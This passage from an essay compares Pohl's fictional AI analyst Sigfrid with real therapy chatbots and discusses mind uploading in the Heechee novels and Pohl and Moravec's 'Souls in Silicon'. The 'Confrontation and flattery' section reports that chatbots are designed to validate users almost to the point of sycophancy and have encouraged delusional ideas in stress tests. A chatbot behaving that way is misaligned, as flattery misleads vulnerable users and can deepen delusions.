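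Researchers at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial of that kind in March 2025. They had trained their chatbot, Therabot, on therapy conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to go on a waiting list. Among the people with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety also improved more with the chatbot.

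ERGO (2026), an insurance company's magazine, describes the gains as roughly comparable to those from ordinary outpatient therapy, and adds that participants trusted the program about as much as they would a human therapist. The first comparison needs caution because the trial assigned nobody to a human therapist. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from receiving any attention at all. The trial followed people for only eight weeks. Researchers also watched the conversations and could step in if someone seemed to be in danger, a protection that people using general chatbots don't have.

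The trial also tested a very different treatment from Sigfrid's. Therabot used cognitive behavioural methods to try to reduce symptoms within weeks, whereas Sigfrid spends the whole novel trying to get a patient to talk about one memory. A trial of this kind can't settle whether a machine could do what Sigfrid does.

Frances expects chatbots to help most people who have everyday problems or milder disorders, but to endanger a minority with more serious ones, including psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. He admits that his predictions rest mostly on intuition and experience. The psychologist Nat Sufrin, who was training as a psychoanalyst, told Spike that chatbots may help some people some of the time. Sufrin considered them more dangerous for people who have nobody else to talk to.

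Frances also wrote that no one was really trying to regulate AI, but that claim was already out of date. In the same month, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, though therapists there may still use AI for administrative work. Sigfrid, which treats Broadhead with no human therapist involved, would probably be illegal in Illinois. A narrower California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

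### Confrontation and flattery

The clearest difference between Sigfrid and most chatbots is that Sigfrid doesn't try to please. Pirate Wires (2025) quotes Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association as saying that companies design chatbots to keep people on the platform as long as possible, and that the chatbots do this by validating users "almost to the point of sycophancy". Frances makes the same complaint and worries most about people with delusions. He cites stress tests in which chatbots encouraged strange ideas they should have challenged.

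Broadhead arrives with a dream he has picked to impress Sigfrid, his computer analyst. A chatbot trained to please him would probably praise the dream and interpret it at length. He would like that, and they could go on to discuss his mother for years. Sigfrid recognizes that he is using the dream to avoid talking about Klara, and won't discuss it.

*Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (Damage, 2025), a psychoanalytic essay, argues that infants grow out of a fantasy of omnipotence through a mixture of frustration and loving care. Therapy that recreates this fantasy, it argues, can push vulnerable people deeper into their delusions. The essay also stresses transference, in which a patient repeats with the therapist the patterns of earlier relationships. In Pohl's novel, Broadhead does this with a machine, treating Sigfrid sometimes as a teacher to please and sometimes as an opponent to beat. The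 treatment depends on his noticing what he is doing.

Confrontation also has risks. Pohl writes both Sigfrid and his patient, so he can make sure that Sigfrid is right about Klara. A real program that pressed someone as hard about the wrong memory could do a lot of harm, and the patient's resistance would look much the same as if the program were right. Chatbots' flattery results from how companies train and sell them, so it needn't be permanent. A developer could train a language model to disagree with its users more often, though people might then stop using it.

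### What the patient can switch off

Broadhead lies on a couch with restraining straps. At one point he asks sulkily whether he has a choice, and Sigfrid tells him he always does. Broadhead still goes to some trouble to get Sigfrid's override command, but it disappoints him.

A chatbot user today starts with more power than Broadhead ever gets. They can close the window, delete the conversation, ask for a gentler tone or try another company's product. This protects them from a bullying machine, but it also makes it very easy to avoid a subject. Broadhead could have avoided talking about Klara for good if he had been able to tell Sigfrid never to mention her again.

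Frances worries that people won't want to switch the machine off. A chatbot is available at any hour and never gets tired or bored, and he thinks some users will come to prefer it to friends, who can be annoying and demanding. Broadhead doesn't face this risk because he dislikes most of his sessions.

### Who keeps the tapes

Sigfrid's recordings are essential to the treatment because they let it confront Broadhead with his own words. Frances also lists a good memory as an advantage of real chatbots. He thinks people find it easier to tell their secrets to a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary apparently did, because they don't expect it to judge them. Broadhead, however, hides things from Sigfrid as he would from a human analyst.

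The danger is that a company can use the recordings for other purposes. Frances warns of blackmail and identity theft, of advertisers using what people say in therapy to sell them things, and of companies training new chatbots on the transcripts. He adds that many therapy chatbots are presented as wellness tools, which exempts them from the stricter privacy rules for medical devices. The novelist Doctorow (2025) also argues against trusting an AI therapist in *Anyone who trusts an AI therapist needs their head examined*, and extends the objection to trusting an AI with trade secrets.

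Neither Whyte nor Vera asks who else could listen to Sigfrid's tapes. Broadhead would have reason to ask, since his fortune comes from a voyage on which he left other people behind.

### Envy

Sigfrid's last line suggests that the machine has feelings, or something close to them. Walton calls Sigfrid self-aware. Pohl is more careful, since Sigfrid envies Broadhead only in a "hypothetical sense". In the chapter that Pohl cut, Broadhead also wonders whether he has been listening to a "crazy electronic fantasy", and he plans to ask S. Ya., a woman he is seeing who knows about computers, whether a machine intelligence could have emotions.

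Real chatbots can produce lines similar to Sigfrid's. Frances and Noorily mention that chatbots give "hauntingly poignant" answers when asked what they would do with one day as a human. But language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that long to be alive, so a chatbot could give such an answer whether or not it felt anything. ELIZA's users credited it with empathy on far less evidence. Pohl's readers have a better reason to believe Sigfrid's remark, because Sigfrid has spent the whole book refusing to tell Broadhead what he wants to hear.

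In the sequels, Pohl came back to the question of what a program can feel. Broadhead dies and carries on as a program himself.

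## Minds stored in machines: the Heechee novels and the case for mind uploading

Broadhead is not the first person in the series to outlive his body. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. A failed version appears in the first sequel to *Gateway*, and by the fourth book people are choosing to be uploaded. In 1993 Pohl and the roboticist Hans Moravec told magazine readers that they might live to try something like it.

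### The Dead Men

*Beyond the blue event horizon* (Pohl, 1980) begins with Wan, a fifteen-year-old boy who has lived alone on two Heechee artifacts since he was four. For company he has the Dead Men, voices he reaches by putting on a headset and dialling a number. They often ignore him, and each seems stuck on "one big thought". Number fifty-seven, who likes to be called Henrietta, keeps drifting from astrophysics to an affair between two of her crewmates. Number fourteen lectures on a poem by T. S. Eliot. Wan's favourite, Tiny Jim, tells him a long story and then admits he made it up.

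The Dead Men were once Gateway prospectors, whose ships took them to the artifacts and then could not be made to leave. Wilcox (2019), in *The Heechee Series by Frederik Pohl*, explains that their personalities and memories survive only imperfectly in the machines, and that the Heechee also stored their own dead. When Wan gets bored with the Dead Men, he switches them off. "It had never occurred to him that their feelings mattered," Pohl writes, which suggests that the Dead Men still have feelings.

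### Broadhead's death and afterlife

In *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984), Wan accidentally frees Klara from the black hole where Broadhead left her. Broadhead dies while chasing them and continues as a stored mind. Kirkus Reviews called this "pseudoliving". He can now access any stored data, so he can narrate scenes he never witnessed.

Albert, a program that imitates Albert Einstein, introduces the novel. In the prologue, available from Baen as *A Chat with My Subset*, Albert makes part of itself act as interviewer, quarrels with that part and threatens to turn it off. Programs in the series do not have firm boundaries. In the previous book, Albert began calling Broadhead "Bobby" and "Robby", much as Sigfrid used to, and Broadhead suspected that his programs were beginning to overlap. Albert admits that who or what Broadhead now is will be "a long and hard problem". Pohl is similarly careful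 in a later chapter, available from Baen as *Aboard the S. Ya*, where he describes the Dead Men as "computer-stored analogs" of the prospectors.

*The Annals of the Heechee* (1987) takes place a century after *Gateway*, according to Publishers Weekly's *Bth-Annals of Heechee*. Broadhead now thinks so fast that he finds living people, whom he calls "meat people", painfully slow. A hostile reader on Goodreads complained that Broadhead can do hundreds of things while a living person finishes a sentence, but spends the time moping.

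The plot depends on people like him. Humans and Heechee both fear the Assassins, beings of pure energy who seem to have wiped out other intelligent species. The Assassins turn out to be less fierce than expected, and according to Wilcox, they leave humans and Heechee alone after discovering that some people store themselves before their bodies wear out because life is better in the computer.

In a further sequel that Pohl published in 2004, according to Kirkus Reviews, a preacher who hates the Heechee dies and continues as a stored mind. He has no say over who owns him and becomes the property of Wan, who is now rich and insane.

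### "Souls in Silicon"

The novels can rely on alien machinery to store minds, but Pohl described a human method in *Souls in Silicon*, an article he wrote with Moravec for the November 1993 issue of the magazine OMNI (Pohl and Moravec, 1993). Moravec had already argued for uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In the article, the reader is a patient, nearly 90, whose doctor says that an incurable abdominal illness will kill them in six months and then offers a "mind transplant".

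The operation makes use of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It has five stages:

1. Surgeons open the skull, and computer specialists slide a very fine comb into the corpus callosum. The comb's teeth slip between the fibres without cutting them.
2. A computer connected to the comb passes signals between the two halves as usual, and records them.
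3. Over time, the computer uses the recordings to build a model of what goes on in the brain.
4. When the model is nearly complete, the computer begins to add signals of its own. It can drown out the natural ones if it needs to.
5. As the brain deteriorates, the computer takes over its functions, and it keeps going when the brain dies.

The comb has about 100,000 teeth with 100,000 connections each, or 10 billion in total. The article says the corpus callosum has half a billion fibres, which would allow 20 connections per fibre. Anatomists more often estimate about 200 million fibres, which would allow 50. The surgical team fits the comb in eight hours, so it would have to make about 350,000 connections per second.

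The patient goes home wearing the computer as a helmet, and the children, now in their fifties and sixties, call the result "Darth Vader". The helmet soon starts supplying batting averages, a recipe from a trip to Paris and 50 years of company accounts, which the patient experiences as memories. It also learns about the patient's friends, tastes and quarrels.

Pohl and Moravec traced the idea of storing minds to Neil R. Jones's story "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), in which aliens put a dead professor's brain into a robot. They thought a computer was more promising because a living brain decays wherever you keep it. They did not mention Pohl's own stored characters, and the Heechee universe appears only as one of several fictional worlds that a computer could simulate for a stored mind to visit on holiday.

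### What the comb would miss

In the article, Pohl and Moravec acknowledged two obstacles. The corpus callosum does not directly reach some important parts of the brain, such as the brainstem and the cerebellum, so the procedure might need more connections elsewhere. Nerve signals are also partly chemical, so a wire alone can't pick up or reproduce everything that passes along a nerve. An interface would be necessary, and they said that nobody knew what form it would take.

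A deeper problem is that most of a mind may never cross from one half of the brain to the other. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which carries signals between the halves. These patients show odd effects in laboratory tests. For example, many cannot name an object if only the right half of the brain receives its image. But they largely keep their memories, their personalities and their ability to hold a conversation. If people can lose these signals and remain recognisably themselves, most of what makes them who they are must be somewhere else.

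The computer would therefore have to infer the rest. By the article's figures, the brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, or 200,000 for each fibre in the corpus callosum. If a fibre carries one signal a second, it would carry nearly 16 million in the six months the patient has left, or about 80 for each of those connections. That might be just enough data, but many connections could have little or no effect on the traffic in that time. For example, a childhood memory that never comes to mind during those months might leave no trace.

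The best reply is that the computer can also send signals, so it could prompt the brain and record how it responds, much as Sigfrid prompts Broadhead. This would uncover more, but two brains that work differently could still respond identically to every prompt the computer tries. The result might be a very good imitation of the patient, with gaps that neither the family nor the machine would detect.

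### Is the machine you?

Even a complete model might be somebody else. Pohl and Moravec say of the computer, "It is you", because it remembers, likes and worries about everything that you do. They then answer a sceptical reader, but most of the reader's questions are about what life in a machine would be like, such as whether you could see, drink wine or have sex. They reply that the brain never senses anything directly and only receives signals, which a computer could supply. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was fully alive although illness had left him almost unable to move. But Hawking still had his own brain, so his example cannot show that a person survives without one.

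Vanderbeke (2024), in *The Digital Hereafter*, sets out the main objection to mind uploading. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins argues that words such as "transfer" and "upload" suggest that something moves from the brain to the computer, when the procedure only makes a copy. He thinks believers in uploading usually reject the idea of a soul but treat the mind like one. The term "mind transplant" and the title of the article it appears in, "Souls in Silicon", are open to that objection. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano compares uploading to the letter Y, because the person and the copy share a past and then separate, and one of them still dies.

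Moravec answered that a person is a pattern, just as a novel is a pattern of words rather than a particular printed copy. Lampadius, in *Immortality and Digital Rebirth in Science Fiction*, traces the idea back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who suggested in the 1950s that it might be possible in principle to send a person as a message. If a person is a pattern, an exact copy of you is you, and so is a second copy. Many people find this hard to accept when they imagine being the original, left behind in the hospital bed.

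The comb seems to avoid the problem because it has no single moment of copying. If one part of your brain fails after the computer has learned to do its work, you notice nothing. A year later another part fails, and again you notice nothing. This is a little like recovery from a stroke, in which healthy areas of the brain take over some of the work of damaged ones, and nobody thinks the patient has been replaced. Two complete people never exist at the same time, so the argument for survival is much better than any argument for surviving a scan.

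It doesn't fit the patient in the article, who is dying of an abdominal disease. The brain may work well until the body fails, and then all of it dies at once. If someone unplugs the helmet the day before, and the model is complete, there is one person in the helmet and another in the bed with a day to live. Leaving the helmet plugged in would make the second person harder to notice, but it's difficult to see how it would save them. Pohl put his name to both verdicts, but Albert's "long and hard problem" is more cautious than "It is you".

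### The forecast and brain emulation today

The story in the 1993 article is set 20 to 50 years ahead, between 2013 and 2043. In the more careful factual passages, Pohl and Moravec warned readers not to count on the procedure by 2001 and accepted that it might take much longer. They thought it a good bet within "the next few computer generations", if it was possible at all.

They compared the wait with the wait for nuclear energy in 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann first split the uranium atom. The first reactor started up only four years later. But Hahn and Strassmann had shown that the basic step worked, whereas in 1993 nobody had copied any part of a human mind.

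Pohl and Moravec expected computers to match the brain's power early in this century, and this computing half of their forecast has done well. Moravec had estimated in *Mind Children* that it would take about ten trillion operations a second. A good graphics card now exceeds that, although some other estimates of the brain's power are far higher.

Progress in connecting computers to brains has been much slower. Neuralink's implant, first placed in a person in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. Pohl and Moravec's comb would have about ten million times as many connections.

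Researchers who want to reproduce a brain have mostly taken a different route. They cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them and use AI to trace cells from one slice to the next. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simplified computer model, which can run on a laptop and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. Pohl and Moravec had credited an ordinary computer of their day with about the brainpower of a housefly, so for the next thirty years researchers mainly lacked a map of the brain.

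Larger brains are much further off. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Later that year, a team led by the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built the simulation from general data about mouse brains, so it does not reproduce any particular mouse's brain.

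That difference is crucial for anyone hoping to survive, because a simulation of a typical human brain would not contain their memories, though it could be very useful to medicine. Vanderbeke adds that scientists still do not know exactly where and how the brain stores memories, so even a perfect map might be hard to read. Slicing also requires a dead brain, which rules out the gradual takeover that makes the comb attractive.

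The forecast has therefore missed its early date by more than a decade. Its later date is still 17 years away, and AI has made the mapping much faster, but no one has yet demonstrated anything close to the operation in the article.

### Paying for eternity

Pohl and Moravec promise eternity to the stored patient, then add, "as long as you go on paying your utility bills." Vanderbeke takes this condition seriously. Stored minds would need buildings, repairs and a constant supply of electricity, and they would have to compete with the living for all of it, although talk of "the cloud" makes them sound weightless.

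In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), uploaded people, called Copies, pay for computing power by the hour, and poorer ones run more slowly. Early in the book, even the fastest run 17 times slower than a living person, so a five-hour visit to an uploaded great-grandfather takes about three and a half days. When a project to control the weather buys up all the computing power, the Copies stop until it has finished. Pohl and Moravec imagined the opposite, a stored patient who does in seconds what takes living friends hours and finds those friends a little dull.

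The article's patient also keeps working. The company repeals its retirement rule for stored minds just before the patient's hundredth birthday, and NASA then makes a better offer, a mission to Pluto. The article presents this as a fresh start. But a person who has to pay for electricity to exist can't easily turn down a job, and the article leaves open what would happen to someone whose skills went out of date.

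### Pohl and Marvin Minsky

Before he talked with Moravec, Pohl had interviewed another AI researcher at length: Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the field and ran its best-known early laboratory, at MIT. The interview is listed in the Science Fiction Oral History Association's *Archives Series FP*, a catalogue of tapes that Pohl donated in 1981. It takes up three sides of tape, which could hold two and a quarter hours. It is undated but probably belongs to a set that Pohl recorded in the late 1970s for a *Playboy* article about the coming decades, which the magazine never published.

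The next tape in the catalogue is an interview with Jerome Lettvin, an MIT neurophysiologist. "Souls in Silicon" warns against giving a stored mind too many new senses, citing Lettvin on people who gain their sight as adults and find it badly disorienting. Pohl may have learned this from Lettvin himself. If so, he was gathering material on minds and machines well before he wrote with Moravec.

It is harder to tell whether Minsky took anything from Pohl. In an interview with Discover, Minsky said that science fiction was "about the only thing I read" and that "we should get rid of death", but did not mention Pohl. He also took part in an online discussion of AI for the magazine *Science Fiction Age* in March 1993, eight months before the OMNI article. *Marvin Minsky 1927-2016* (Edelman, 2016) names the other participants as Geoffrey Landis and Arlan Andrews, so Pohl did not take part.

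### Pohl among the writers on uploading

Pohl wrote about copied minds long before the Heechee books. In "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955), an explosion kills the people of a town, and a businessman copies their minds into tiny robots in a model of the town to test advertisements on them. *Downloading Consciousness* (Inafuku, Lampert and colleagues, 2010), a student project at Stanford, credits this story with introducing mind uploading. That is probably too generous, because SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* entry includes a 1943 story by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore in which a computer is haunted by a dead man's despair, though perhaps not by his whole personality.

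The encyclopedia also lists "The Schematic Man", a story about a man who turns himself into a computer program, which Pohl published in *Playboy* in January 1969. According to Vanderbeke, the pathologist George M. Martin was apparently the first person to propose uploading, in 1971. Martin may well have been the first scientist to propose it in a journal, but Pohl had already imagined it twice by then.

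Academic critics have mostly overlooked Pohl. Lampadius surveys uploading in fiction from William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) to Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), and looks back as far as Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956). He cites Moravec but never mentions Pohl, and Vanderbeke doesn't mention Pohl either. One reason may be that such surveys concentrate on cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about hackers and computer networks that *Neuromancer* made famous, while the Heechee novels look like space adventure. The SF Encyclopedia does list *Heechee Rendezvous*, alongside *Permutation City*, among the novels in which more or less everyone can have a software afterlife.

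No one seems to have cited the Dead Men in the debate about chatbots of the dead, either. In 2016 the software developer Eugenia Kuyda made one from the text messages of a friend who had died, and several companies now sell similar services. These programs learn from what people wrote, whereas Pohl's machines hold what is left of the prospectors' own memories. But a bereaved relative might recognise Wan's experience of a familiar voice that sometimes makes sense and sometimes repeats itself or invents things.

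*Neuromancer* has a character much like Pohl's stored minds. McCoy Pauley is a dead hacker who survives as a recording. He can help with a job but cannot change, and he asks to be erased when it is over. Pohl's Henrietta, who cannot stop going over her last mission, appeared four years earlier.
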